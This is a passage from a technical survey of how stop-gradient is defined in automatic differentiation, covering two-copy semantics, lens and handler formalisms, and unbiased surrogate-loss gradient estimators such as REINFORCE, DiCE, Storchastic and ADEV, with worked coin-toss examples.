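Shen and colleagues give the example of a loss that trains a model f to match a target built from f's derivative with respect to its input x. The loss is the expected value of ‖f(x) − sg(∇ₓf(x))·y‖², where y is a label. Autodiff differentiates only the first f. The full gradient would also need the derivative of ∇ₓf with respect to the parameters, a second derivative of the network that takes a lot of computation.

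The two-copy definition repairs the proof by logical relation that fails for the ordinary derivative. In that proof, each intermediate number was a function f(t) of the input, and the software had to compute the pair (f, f′). In the repaired proof, each intermediate number is a function F(s, t) of two copies of the input, and the software must compute F and its derivative in s, both at s = t. The input is F(s, t) = s, with the pair (t, 1). Sums, products and sines still satisfy the condition, because the ordinary differentiation rules apply when t is fixed. Stop-gradient turns F(s, t) into F(t, t), which does not vary with s. The correct pair is therefore (F(t, t), 0), which is what the software returns.

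For any program built from smooth operations and stop-gradient, the autodiff gradient equals the derivative with respect to the first copy. Shen and colleagues check on their example that this derivative matches PyTorch's gradient, and the induction extends the result to all other such programs.

If the output of one program O₁ is the input to another, O₂, the combined program is O₂(O₁(s, t), O₁(t, t)). The parts of O₂ outside its stop-gradients use the live version of the intermediate result, and the parts inside use the frozen one. For example, applying y·sg(y) to y = x·sg(x) gives (st)·t² = st³. At s = t = x, its value is x⁴ and its derivative in s is x³, which matches the result of running autodiff through the two steps.

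### Two answers for the second derivative

Shen and colleagues define only first derivatives, and there are two natural ways to continue.

One way to take the second derivative is to differentiate twice in the first argument before setting the arguments equal. For O(a, b) = ab this gives 0, as do the rewriting rules and JAX. The same method reproduces the rewriting calculus's derivatives at every order.

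The other is to set the arguments equal after the first differentiation, which gives the function x, and then differentiate x to get 1.

A library returns 0 for the nested derivative, but the training update changes at rate 1 as x changes, and the behaviour of training depends on this rate. Gradient descent on x·sg(x) replaces x with x − ηx = (1 − η)x, so it converges if the step size η is between 0 and 2 and diverges if η is larger than 2. A second derivative of 0 would suggest that the gradient is the same everywhere, with no upper limit on the step size. The curvature that a library computes for a loss containing stop-gradient can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to choose a step size or judge stability.

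Writing the loss as a function of two arguments in the code as well fixes this. The programmer uses the library to take the derivative with respect to the first argument, passes x as both arguments, and differentiates the result with respect to x. Since this version contains no stop-gradient, the last step differentiates through both arguments, and the library returns 1.

### From parameters to whole models

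Shen and colleagues also give the definition for functionals, which take an entire function as their input and return a number. A loss is a functional if one regards the model f itself as the thing to adjust, without worrying about the parameters that produce it. The construction is the same as before. One writes the loss as O[f₁, f₂], with f₂ in the places inside a stop-gradient, and perturbs only the first function:

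δL[f; h] = the derivative of O[f + εh, f] with respect to ε, at ε = 0.

Here h is another function, and δL[f; h] is the rate at which the loss changes as f moves in the direction of h. In the cases Shen and colleagues study, this rate equals the average of g(x)·h(x) over the inputs x, where the function g, called the semi-gradient, depends on f but not on h.

For functionals, the counterpart of x·sg(x) is the average of f(x)·sg(f(x)) over the inputs. Its two-copy form is the average of f₁(x)·f₂(x). Perturbing only f₁ by εh adds ε times the average of h(x)·f(x), so the semi-gradient is f, whereas the gradient without the stop-gradient would be 2f.

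Working with whole functions makes the analysis independent of how a network encodes f, but it assumes an idealised model that can represent any function in the class. Training a real network adjusts only its parameters θ. By the chain rule, the semi-gradient in θ is the average of g(x)·∇f(x), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. This average is zero when g is zero, but it can also be zero when g is not, if no small change to the parameters moves f in a useful direction. A proof that training stops only at the right function therefore needs a further argument to apply to a particular network. Shen and colleagues use the functional version to work out where training stops for a family of such losses.

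The definition needs some care if the loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the input, as in their example. A library's stop-gradient blocks derivatives with respect to every variable, not just the parameters. Take f(x) = θx with θ = 3. If the program computes ∇ₓ sg(θx), the library returns 0, but copying only the parameters gives ∇ₓ(θ′x) = θ′ = 3, so even the loss values differ. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the stop-gradient outside the inner derivative, as sg(∇ₓf(x)). The rewriting rules handle both cases correctly, since ∇ₓ applied to any sg(a) is 0.

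### Separate forward and backward maps

Reverse-mode software stores two pieces of code for each operation, so another option is to define a program's meaning as such a pair. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) does this with lenses, a structure from category theory.

A lens has a forward map f, which takes an input a to an output f(a), and a backward map f*. The backward map takes the original input a together with a gradient v that arrives at the output, and returns a gradient f*(a, v) for the input. If a second lens (g, g*) follows the first, the forward map of the whole is g(f(a)) and its backward map is

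f*(a, g*(f(a), v)).

The gradient first goes back through g, at the value that g received on the way forward, and then through f. This is backpropagation.

Every smooth function f has a standard lens, whose backward map multiplies v by the transpose of the matrix of partial derivatives of f at a. The chain rule means that composing two standard lenses gives the standard lens of the composite function. But the definition of a lens does not require f* to be related to the derivative of f. Cruttwell and colleagues use this freedom to represent the parameter update as a lens whose forward map returns the parameters p unchanged and whose backward map takes an incoming change p′ to p + p′, where the standard lens of the identity function would return p′. Their learning rate is also a lens, whose backward map returns the constant −ε whatever the loss was.

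The extended version, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), adds generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The optimiser creates this opposition by descending the gradient for one network and ascending it for the other, which is an alternative to putting a gradient-reversal layer inside the model.

These papers use the freedom for optimisers and learning rates, but it leaves room for stop-gradient as well. Its forward map is the identity, and its backward map returns 0. The program x·sg(x) is then a composite of three lenses:

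| Step | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Copy x | x goes to (x, x) | (u, v) goes to u + v |
| Stop-gradient on the second copy | (a, b) goes to (a, b) | (u, v) goes to (u, 0) |
| Multiply | (a, b) goes to ab | v goes to (bv, av) |

The last column, read from the bottom up, shows an incoming gradient v becoming (xv, xv), then (xv, 0), then xv. The lens of the whole program therefore has the forward map x² and the backward map xv. Without the middle step, the backward map would be 2xv, so x·sg(x) and x·x have different lenses although they compute the same function.

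However, a program's lens does not determine its second derivative. The expressions ½x² + ½sg(x²) and x·sg(x) have the same lens, with forward map x² and backward map xv, but differentiating the programs twice gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The backward map xv is a plain function that does not show whether its x came through a stop-gradient, so differentiating it in the ordinary way gives 1 for both.

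*Kan Extension Transformers* describes detach itself as the step from (f, f*) to (f, 0). It presents this step as a boundary between the values a model uses and the paths along which it learns, but proves no theorem about nested derivatives or substitution. It also writes f* as a map from output gradients to input gradients, omitting the original input a. The lens version makes a explicit, which matters because the backward map of most operations depends on it.

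Setting an operation's backward map to 0 is nearly the same as placing a stop-gradient after the operation. With the stop-gradient, the operation's own backward map still runs, but it receives 0. A true derivative maps 0 to 0 because it is linear, and the backward maps of gradient reversal, straight-through rounding and clipping also map 0 to 0. The two approaches differ for the parameter-update lens, whose backward map sends 0 to p + 0 = p.

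### Languages with programmable derivatives

*Programming Backpropagation with Reverse Handlers for Arrows* (Sanada, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) presents a language that gives programmers a way to write lenses. The description of a network only names its operations, and a separate piece of code, the reverse handler, supplies two clauses for each one. The forward clause takes the input and returns the output, along with any data to save. The backward clause takes the incoming gradient and the saved data, and returns a gradient for the input.

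For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix w, the forward clause reads w from memory, returns wx and saves both w and x. The backward clause receives a gradient y that already includes the learning rate. It changes the stored matrix to w − yxᵀ and passes wᵀy back to the previous layer. Because the backward clause updates the matrix, the training step is part of the program's meaning.

Sanada and colleagues include straight-through rounding among their worked examples. They point out that the reverse differential categories on which they build cannot express it on their own, because each function in such a category comes with its own reverse derivative and a programmer cannot choose the backward map.

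Stop-gradient needs only a backward clause that returns 0. The worked examples do not include it, but it appears in a convention that keeps them short. An operation whose clauses are omitted runs as usual and sends back 0, so its output is detached.

The paper proves soundness and adequacy. Soundness means, roughly, that running a program step by step never changes its denotational meaning, and adequacy means that this meaning determines the result of the run. Both theorems hold for any choice of backward clause, so stop-gradient does not break them, though it does break theorems about true derivatives. For the same reason, they do not guarantee that a backward clause is the derivative of anything.

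In *Composing Automatic Differentiation with Custom Derivatives of Higher-Order Functions*, Estep (2024) starts with a small functional language that has an operator for reverse-mode differentiation, and adds an operator that attaches a hand-written derivative to a function. The attached derivative has no effect when the function is called. Differentiating the function returns the attached code, and the language does not check that this code matches the function. The new operator has its own derivative rule, so programs can differentiate code that contains it and then differentiate the result.

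Estep aims to make derivatives more accurate, not to block them. For instance, a library might compute sin x by joining pieces of parabolas. Differentiating that code twice gives a piecewise constant function, which approximates −sin x poorly. A derivative attached to the sine function can call the library's cosine instead.

In another example, a program computes √a by repeatedly replacing a guess x with (x + a/x)/2 until it stops changing. The answer does not depend on the first guess, so the attached custom rule returns a gradient of 0 for that guess. This zero backward map is the true derivative, with respect to the first guess, of the mathematical function that the program approximates.

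In both languages, the second derivative of x·sg(x) depends on how one implements stop-gradient. The code for differentiating sg returns a value and a backward map, and the value can be either x itself or the result of calling sg on x again. Both choices give the same loss value and first derivative. However, the first-derivative program for x·sg(x) returns the value of the second factor, which is either x or sg(x) depending on the choice. Differentiating again gives 1 if the program returns x and 0 if it returns sg(x).

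Sanada and colleagues' convention for omitted clauses calls the operation again, so an outer handler can also handle it and block the derivative a second time. Estep's examples also refer back to the function with the attached derivative. Following either pattern gives 0, as in JAX. The simpler version, with plain x, produces a stop-gradient that works only once, and tests of first derivatives would not reveal the difference.

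### Expectations, branches and loops

The definitions differ more in what they cover than in what they say about x·sg(x):

| Definition | Treats stop-gradient itself | Second derivative of x·sg(x) | Expectations | Branches and loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Storchastic* | Yes | 0 | Yes, if evaluation leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged | No rules |
| *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* | Yes | 0 | Only after evaluation | No rules |
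| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Not defined | Ordinary integrals | No rules |
| Cruttwell and colleagues | Permit it | Not determined | No sampling step | No |
| *Kan Extension Transformers* | Yes | Not determined | No rules | No rules |
| Sanada and colleagues | Permit it | 0 or 1, depending on the forward clause | No rules | Left out for simplicity |
| Estep | Permits it | 0 or 1, depending on the attached code | No rules | Yes, but without a formal proof |

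Expectations matter because many training losses are averages over random samples. An expectation over finitely many outcomes is a weighted sum, and the rewriting rules cover sums and products, so one can move eval inside the expectation as long as the probabilities evaluate to themselves.

*Storchastic* extends this to continuous distributions by using the definition of an integral as a limit of sums. None of its rules mentions limits, so strictly speaking the extension needs one more rule. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* instead treats the integral of an expression that contains stop-gradient as undefined. Its derivations first find and evaluate the gradient for a fixed set of samples, which removes every stop-gradient, so the integrand is an ordinary function when they take the expectation. This restriction makes little difference in practice, since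 a training program only handles finitely many samples.

Using two copies of the parameters avoids this difficulty, because O is an ordinary function and its expectation is an ordinary integral. The definition must still specify which copy the sampling distribution uses. In the earlier coin example, the expected loss is the probability of heads, θ. If the toss uses θ′, then O(θ, θ′) = θ′, and the derivative in the first argument is 0, which is what autodiff returns, whereas if the toss uses θ, the derivative is 1, the true derivative of the expected loss. Ordinary sampling code therefore behaves as if the distribution's parameters were wrapped in a stop-gradient. The unbiasedness theorems for DiCE and *Storchastic* concern ways to undo this.

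Branches and loops also hide a stop-gradient, because autodiff differentiates only the branch that the program took. The two-copy definition can express this if every test reads the second copy. The program "if x = 0 then 0 else x" becomes

O(a, b) = 0 if b = 0, and a otherwise.

At x = 0 the second argument is 0, so O(a, 0) is 0 for every a, and its derivative in a is 0, which matches autodiff. The same is true of relu(x) − relu(−x) if relu tests the second copy and returns either the first copy or 0. Both terms are then 0 at x = 0, and the derivative is again 0, as in autodiff.

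The same argument applies to any program built from smooth operations, branches, loops and stop-gradients. Fixing the second copy fixes the outcome of every test and the number of times each loop runs. The program then reduces to a sequence of smooth operations on the first copy, so the chain rule applies. In exact arithmetic, the autodiff gradient is therefore the derivative of O in its first argument at every input where the program finishes. No measure-zero set of inputs has to be excluded, because errors at kinks and the effect of stop-gradient are both treated as dependence on the parameters through the second copy.

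## Surrogate losses that estimate the gradient of an expectation

A parameter can change an average loss in two ways, one of which is by making some outcomes more likely than others. Autodiff omits this contribution because ordinary sampling code in effect detaches the parameters of the sampling distribution. Surrogate losses restore the missing part of the gradient, usually with a stop-gradient (sg). The correct result is known in advance to be the gradient of the expected loss, so one can prove whether a given surrogate produces it.

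### The score-function estimator

*ADEV* gives a small example of the problem. A program tosses a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and the loss is 0 for heads and −θ/2 for tails. The expected loss is (1 − θ)·(−θ/2) = (θ² − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = ½. Raising θ lowers the loss on tails but also makes tails less likely, and autodiff accounts only for the first effect. It returns −½ on tails and 0 on heads, which averages to −(1 − θ)/2. This is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so gradient descent keeps raising θ past ½ and towards 1, where the expected loss is the same as at θ = 0.

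To find the missing term, suppose that outcome x has probability p(x) and loss f(x), and that both can depend on θ. The expected loss is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all outcomes. By the product rule, its gradient is the sum of p∇f + f∇p. A program can estimate the p∇f part by drawing samples and averaging ∇f, because samples turn up in proportion to p. The f∇p part lacks the factor p, but ∇p = p∇log p, which supplies it. Therefore

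∇E[f] = E[∇f + f·∇log p].

The expression inside the brackets on the right is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE. It does not use the derivative of f with respect to the outcome x, so it works for discrete outcomes such as coin tosses.

In the example at θ = 0.2, the loss on tails is −0.1 and the log-probability of tails, log(1 − θ), has derivative −1/0.8 = −1.25. The estimator returns −0.5 + (−0.1)(−1.25) = −0.375 on tails and 0 on heads. Tails come up 80% of the time, so the average is −0.3, which equals the true derivative, θ − ½, whereas autodiff alone averages −0.4.

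A programmer can make autodiff return this estimator by writing the loss as

f + sg(f)·log p.

The autodiff gradient of the surrogate f + sg(f)·log p is ∇f + f·∇log p. Without the stop-gradient, it would also include log p·∇f, which is not part of the gradient of the expected loss. If f does not depend on θ directly, sg(f)·log p is enough.

The value of this surrogate loss says little about training. Take the simpler coin whose loss is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that the expected loss is θ. Gradient descent lowers θ towards 0, and the expected loss falls all the way. The average value of sg(f)·log p is θ·log θ. From θ = 0.5 it falls from −0.347 to −0.368, reaches its minimum at θ = 1/e, about 0.37, and then climbs back towards 0. Anyone watching the printed number would think that training had gone wrong at that point. (Plain sampling code has the opposite fault, a right value with a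 wrong gradient, as do some of the KL penalties used in language-model training.)

The estimator is right only on average. For the simpler coin at θ = 0.5, it returns 2 on heads and 0 on tails, while the true derivative is 1. A common way to reduce this noise is to subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the loss before multiplying by ∇log p. This leaves the average unchanged as long as b does not depend on the outcome, because E[∇log p] is the sum of ∇p over all outcomes, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. With b = ½, the coin's estimates become (1 − ½)·2 = 1 on heads and (0 − ½)·(−2) = 1 on tails, so the noise disappears, though in realistic problems a baseline only reduces it.

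### Programs with many random steps

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) extended the surrogate to programs that draw many samples, some of which depend on earlier ones. A stochastic computation graph represents such a program as a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities computed from it. Parameters have no incoming arrows. Every other node is either a deterministic function of its parents or a sample from a distribution that depends on them. The loss is the sum of the cost nodes, which have no outgoing arrows.

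The surrogate loss for a graph is

L = Σ log p(w)·Q_w + Σ c,

where the first sum runs over the sampled nodes w and the second over the costs c. The number Q_w is the sum of the sampled costs that w influences, held fixed as if inside a stop-gradient. Schulman and colleagues proved that the average of ∇L is the gradient of the expected total cost. Once the samples are drawn, L is an ordinary deterministic program, so standard backpropagation can differentiate it.

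Q_w omits the costs that w cannot affect, which reduces noise in the gradient estimate. In an example from *ADEV*, a program tosses a coin x, then a coin y, and has costs c₁(x) and c₂(x, y). The surrogate multiplies the log-probability of x by c₁ + c₂ and the log-probability of y by c₂ alone. Including c₁ in the factor for y would not bias the estimate, for the same reason that a baseline does not, but it would add noise.

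Schulman and colleagues also mention a case in which the surrogate's value does mean something: when the costs are negative and certain other conditions hold, it is an upper bound on the true objective. One can check this for a single sampling step whose losses f are all negative and do not depend on θ directly. Let θ′ be the parameter value at which the program drew its samples, and let r be the ratio of an outcome's probability under θ to its probability under θ′. Since log r ≤ r − 1 and f is negative, f·log r ≥ f·(r − 1). Averaging both sides over samples drawn at θ′ gives

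E_θ[f] ≤ E_θ′[f] + E_θ′[f·log r].

The right-hand side is the averaged surrogate plus a constant, and the two sides are equal at θ = θ′. Any change of θ from θ′ that lowers the averaged surrogate therefore lowers the expected loss by at least as much. With positive losses the inequality reverses, so lowering the surrogate no longer guarantees a lower expected loss.

### Second derivatives and DiCE

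The theorem for stochastic computation graphs concerns first derivatives. Some methods in reinforcement learning and meta-learning (training a model so that it learns new tasks quickly) also need second derivatives. Differentiating the same surrogate loss twice gives incorrect second derivatives.

For the simpler coin, the expected loss is θ, so the true second derivative is 0. On heads, the surrogate sg(f)·log p is log θ, whose second derivative is −1/θ², or −4 at θ = 0.5. On tails, the second derivative is 0. The surrogate's second derivative therefore averages −2 at θ = 0.5, instead of the correct 0.

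According to *DiCE* (2018), Schulman and colleagues proposed estimating higher-order derivatives by treating the gradient estimate as a new cost and building another surrogate from it. But the first surrogate contains the sampled costs as fixed numbers, so the second round omits their dependence on θ. For the coin with loss −θ/2 on tails, the true second derivative is 1 at every θ. The repeated surrogate gives ½ on average, because the exact formula contains the product ∇f·∇log p twice and fixing the costs removes one copy.

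DiCE instead multiplies the loss by box(log p), where box(a) = exp(a − sg(a)) is the expression whose notation the rewriting rules repaired. With a = log p, this factor is

exp(log p − sg(log p)) = p/sg(p).

Multiplying f by p/sg(p) leaves the loss's value unchanged and adds f·∇log p to the gradient, so the first derivative of (p/sg(p))·f is again the score-function estimator. The two surrogates have different second and higher derivatives. For the coin, the DiCE loss on heads is θ/sg(θ), which is linear in θ with slope 1/0.5 = 2, so its second derivative is zero.

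| Average at θ = 0.5 | sg(f)·log p | DiCE | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.347 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First derivative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second derivative | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In the exponential form, the second derivative on heads is (∇log p)² plus the second derivative of log p, which is 4 − 4 = 0. The naive surrogate includes only the second term, −4.

The two-copy definition of stop-gradient explains why DiCE is right at every order. Let the live copy be θ and the frozen copy θ′. Sampling uses θ′, so the average DiCE loss is the sum over outcomes of

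p_θ′(x) · (p_θ(x)/p_θ′(x)) · f_θ(x) = p_θ(x)·f_θ(x).

If every outcome possible under θ is also possible under θ′, the frozen copy cancels, leaving the true expected loss as a function of θ. All its derivatives in θ are therefore correct. In the naive surrogate, the corresponding sum has terms p_θ′(x)·(f_θ(x) + f_θ′(x)·log p_θ(x)). The sum has the same slope as the expected loss at θ = θ′, but a different shape as a function of θ.

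For a graph with several costs, DiCE multiplies each cost by box of the summed log-probabilities of all samples that influence it. It therefore assigns credit as the earlier surrogate does.

### Storchastic's theorem

DiCE uses the plain score-function estimator, which can be very noisy, at every sampling step. *Storchastic* lets the programmer choose a different estimator for each step and gives conditions under which the combination is still unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient. An estimator has four parts: a proposal distribution, from which the program draws one or more values; a weight for each value; a gradient function, which replaces log p inside box; and a control variate, a term that averages 0 and reduces noise.

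A score-function estimator that draws m values has weight 1/m and gradient function log p. Its control variate can be (1 − box(log p))·b, where b is the average loss of the other m − 1 values. This expression equals 0, so it does not change the printed loss, but its first derivative, −b·∇log p, subtracts the baseline.

The theorem states that the n-th derivative of the resulting surrogate, as an autodiff library computes it, is an unbiased estimate of the n-th derivative of the expected cost. The functions and probabilities in the programmer's own model must be identical under evaluation, which in practice means that they contain no stop-gradient that changes a derivative. Each sampling step must also satisfy four conditions at every order from 0 to n, with order 0 standing for the value itself:

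- For any function f of the sampled value, the weighted sum of box(gradient function)·f has, on average, the same derivatives as the expectation of f.
- The weighted control variate and all its derivatives average 0.
- The derivatives of the summed weights average 0. Detached weights satisfy this trivially.
- The probabilities of the proposal distribution evaluate to themselves, so no stop-gradient hides in the sampling.

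Each condition concerns a single sampling step, so someone who invents an estimator has to check the estimator only once. The proof then replaces each sampling step in the program with the expectation it estimates, starting from the last step and moving back to the first.

The score-function estimator, importance sampling and full enumeration of a finite set of outcomes satisfy the conditions at every order n, but several other estimators satisfy them only up to first order. One of these is the measure-valued derivative, which expresses the gradient of a distribution as a scaled difference of two distributions. For example, if x is a count drawn from a Poisson distribution and f is the loss, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the rate is the average of f(x + 1) − f(x). A program can estimate this by evaluating f at both x and x + 1, but in Storchastic, differentiating again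 does not give an unbiased estimate of the second derivative.

The requirement on the programmer's model excludes losses that produce semi-gradients. If a cost contains a detached target, as in temporal-difference learning, the theorem does not guarantee that autodiff returns the gradient of the expected cost.

An unbiased estimator can still require many loss evaluations. If every sampling step draws several values, the rest of the program must run separately for each value, so the number of loss evaluations is the product of the numbers drawn at each step. Storchastic runs these evaluations in parallel as one large array, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of sampling steps.

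### One ratio in a particle filter

*Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass*, by Adam Ścibior and Frank Wood, uses the same ratio to repair the particle filter, a well-known algorithm that tracks something hidden, such as a robot's position, from a series of noisy observations. The filter keeps N guesses, called particles. At each time step it moves every particle at random, weights it by how well it explains the new observation, and then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. If w is the weight of a particle and W_t is the sum of the weights at step t, the product of the W_t estimates the probability of the observations under the model. Training the model means raising the logarithm of that probability.

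Resampling makes particle filters hard to differentiate. It chooses particles according to their weights, which depend on the model's parameters θ, and then resets every weight to 1/N. Autodiff cannot differentiate through the choice, so the gradient omits the effect of earlier weights. According to Ścibior and Wood, programmers usually ignore this omission, and the resulting bias remains even with infinitely many particles. Applying DiCE to each resampling step accounts for the effect, but it adds a term that multiplies the whole log-probability estimate by a sum over all particles and time steps. This term is so noisy that programmers tend to drop it, which brings back the bias.

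Ścibior and Wood's correction changes the reset weight from 1/N to

(1/N)·v/sg(v),

where v is the copied particle's share of the total weight before resampling. The value is still 1/N, so the filter's outputs do not change. The gradient of the log-weight after resampling, however, is now ∇log v instead of 0.

Two time steps are enough to see the effect. Suppose that the distribution which moves the particles does not depend on θ. After the first observation, a particle's share v is its weight divided by W₁, so ∇log v is ∇log p₁ − ∇log W₁, where p₁ is the model's probability for that particle's first move and the first observation. After the second observation, the gradient of log W₂ is the average over particles, by weight, of

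∇log p₁ − ∇log W₁ + ∇log p₂.

Adding ∇log W₁ gives the gradient of the whole log-probability estimate and cancels the middle term. The result is the weighted average of ∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂, where each surviving particle contributes the gradient for its entire path. Without the correction, ∇log W₂ would contain only ∇log p₂. The first observation's gradient would then use the weights from before the second observation, so a particle that fit the first observation well but the second poorly would still influence the parameter update.

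Statisticians already knew this weighted average over paths. Poyiadjis and colleagues derived it in 2011 from Fisher's identity, ∇log p(y) = E[∇log p(x, y)], where y is the observations and the average is over hidden paths x given y. The identity follows from writing ∇p(y)/p(y) as a sum over paths. The estimator is consistent, so it approaches the true gradient as the number of particles grows. It needed hand-written code before the ratio was introduced, but ordinary autodiff now returns it.

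The estimator is biased with finitely many particles, but the gradient of the product of the W_t, before taking the logarithm, is unbiased. In the two-copy view, the ratio corrects for resampling at θ′, so the expected product is the true probability of the observations under θ, whatever θ′ is. The expected logarithm of the product is not the logarithm of that probability, and its dependence on θ′ cancels only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

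### A language for derivatives of expected values

DiCE and Storchastic supply formulas that a programmer writes into an otherwise ordinary program. *ADEV* instead builds differentiation of expected values into a programming language and proves that the result is correct for every program the language accepts. It transforms a program that takes a parameter θ and returns a random number. The new program also returns a random number, whose expected value is the derivative of the original program's expected value with respect to θ.

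ADEV extends forward mode, which pairs each number with its derivative. These pairs cannot handle a coin toss on their own, because heads or tails is not a number and has no derivative, even though the probability of heads can change smoothly with θ. ADEV therefore passes each sampling operation the rest of the program as a function that it can call on any outcome. The function returns estimates of the final loss and its derivative, and the sampling operation must combine these into estimates of the average loss over outcomes and its derivative.

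The language has two versions of the coin toss, which have the same meaning but different derivative code:

- The enumerating version runs the rest of the program on both heads and tails, and averages the two pairs with weights (θ, 1) and (1 − θ, −1). The product rule for pairs does the remaining work.
- The score-function version tosses the coin once, runs the rest of the program on the outcome, receives a pair (l, l′), and returns (l, l′ + l·∇log p).

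For the coin with loss −θ/2 on tails, at θ = 0.2, the tails pair is (−0.1, −0.5). Enumeration multiplies it by (0.8, −1) and gets (−0.08, −0.4 + 0.1) = (−0.08, −0.3), which is exact. The score-function version returns a derivative of −0.375 on tails and 0 on heads, as calculated above, and their average is also −0.3. Enumeration has less noise, but with many coin tosses the number of paths through the program soon becomes too large to enumerate.

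The correctness proof again uses a logical relation. For a random number, the software must return a random pair whose averages are the expected value and its derivative, rather than the exact pair (f, f′). A sampling operation satisfies the relation if it produces such a pair whenever the rest of the program does. For the score-function coin toss, this condition amounts to the formula ∇E[f] = E[∇f + f·∇log p], where f is the rest of the program. Once each basic operation satisfies the relation, the standard induction extends the result to every program built from them.

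Continuous distributions need one more assumption, because their expectations are integrals and one cannot always swap a derivative with an integral. ADEV requires local domination, which means that near every θ, a single function with a finite integral must bound the size of the derivative inside the integral. The system writes out the exact expression the user has to check. Programs that sample only from finite sets of outcomes satisfy the condition automatically.

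### Tracked and untracked numbers

A comparison such as x ≤ 3 jumps from true to false, so its derivative code can only return 0. Whether this causes an error depends on how x was generated. Suppose x has a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the program returns 1 if x ≤ 3 and 0 otherwise. The expected value is the probability that x ≤ 3. At θ = 3, this probability is ½ and its derivative with respect to θ is −0.399.

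The score-function estimator multiplies the returned 0 or 1 by ∇log p = x − θ, and the average of this product is the correct gradient. Reparameterisation instead writes the sample as x = θ + ε, where the noise ε does not depend on θ, and differentiates through x. The result depends on θ only through the comparison, and automatic differentiation treats the comparison's derivative as 0, so the gradient estimate is always 0.

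ADEV distinguishes these cases with two types of real number. Tracked numbers carry a derivative, and the program may use them only smoothly. Untracked numbers carry no derivative, so the program may use them in any way, including in comparisons. A normal sample drawn for the score-function estimator is untracked, because θ affects the result through the sample's probability, not its value. A reparameterised sample is tracked. The ≤ operator accepts only untracked numbers, so the type checker allows the first program and rejects the second.

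A program may convert an untracked number to a tracked one by attaching a derivative of 0, but not the reverse. The logical relation requires every untracked number to be constant in θ once the random choices are fixed, so dropping its derivative is safe.

Stop-gradient would be the forbidden conversion. *ADEV* describes it as a forced cast from tracked to untracked numbers and concludes that it "cannot be soundly added" to the language. Applied to θ, the cast would produce an untracked number that changes with θ. Untracked numbers have no derivative part, so no derivative code could repair this. If the language had the cast anyway, the type checker would accept the comparison sg(θ) ≤ 3 and the product θ·sg(θ). For the product, the correctness theorem would then imply that the derivative of θ² is θ.

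Under the two-copy definition, θ is the correct derivative of θ·sg(θ), but only with respect to the live copy of θ. ADEV is guaranteed to compute the derivative of the expected return value. This is a stronger guarantee, and it fails if programs can use stop-gradient without restriction.

### Stop-gradient inside a proved operation

The language does allow a new basic operation whose derivative code discards some derivative information, provided that someone proves the operation correct as a whole. ADEV's example is importance sampling with the detached weight p/sg(q). The derivative code draws x from the proposal distribution q and multiplies this weight, together with its derivative, by the pair that the rest of the program returns for x.

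To see why this is correct, let q depend on its own parameter η. For every η, the average of (p_θ(x)/q_η(x))·f_θ(x) over samples from q_η equals the average of f_θ under p_θ, so η affects the noise in the estimate but not its expected value. We can therefore hold η fixed while differentiating with respect to θ, even if the program sets η = θ. Under the usual regularity conditions, the derivative moves inside the average, which gives the expression that the code computes.

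For the coin with loss 1 on heads, take θ = 0.5 and a proposal that gives heads with probability 0.8. On heads, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and its derivative is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The averages are 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the correct expected loss and derivative. If the proposal is p itself, the weight is p/sg(p) and the operation reduces to the score-function estimator. Without the stop-gradient, the weight would be p/p, which has derivative 0, so the estimate of the derivative would be 0 instead of 1.

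The program around such an operation never handles a detached number, so the rest of the correctness proof needs no changes. ADEV adds a particle filter in the same way, with Ścibior and Wood's estimator as its derivative code and their unbiasedness theorem as the proof. ADEV can also use estimators from Storchastic, such as the one that uses the other samples' average loss as a baseline. In Storchastic, that estimator fails if the program uses the sample in a Python "if" statement, because the sample is an array of several values. ADEV calls the rest of the program separately for each value, so the program can branch on it.

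The guarantee covers only first derivatives in exact arithmetic. Forward mode also takes too much computation for networks with many parameters. The type checker rejects some harmless programs, such as relu(x − θ) with x drawn from a normal distribution, where x lands on the kink with probability 0. The proof does not cover general recursion, though the prototype differentiates many recursive programs correctly. One that it cannot handle by enumeration tosses a coin until it lands heads. The program stops with probability 1, but its derivative never finishes because there are infinitely many paths to enumerate.

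### Gradients from paired runs

An estimator can be unbiased and still be too inaccurate to use. *GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) keeps the expected value as the target but changes how a programmer derives an estimator. A derivative compares the program at θ with the program at θ + ε for a very small ε. Running the two independently is impractical, because dividing the difference between their results by ε makes the variance grow like 1/ε². GradInf instead couples the runs so that they share their randomness, then treats the comparison as probabilistic inference, which means working out likely values of unknown quantities from known ones.

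For a coin at θ = 0.5, a coupled program draws one number ω uniformly between 0 and 1. The original coin shows heads if ω < 0.5, and the shifted coin shows heads if ω < 0.5 + ε. Nearly every pair of tosses agrees and contributes nothing to the difference. GradInf therefore fixes the original run and works out how the shifted run could differ. If the original toss was heads, the shifted toss is heads too. If the original was tails, the shifted toss is heads with probability ε/0.5 = 2ε. With a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the estimated derivative is 0 after heads and 2 after tails, which averages to 1.

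In a longer program, one changed toss can alter everything that follows, and the programmer can choose among established inference algorithms to estimate the effect. GradInf then applies standard autodiff, in forward or reverse mode, to the inference algorithm. Arya and colleagues prove that the program transformations are sound with respect to a denotational semantics, again using logical relations. Many older estimators correspond to particular choices of coupling and inference algorithm in this scheme, including the score-function estimator, measure-valued derivatives and even the straight-through estimator.

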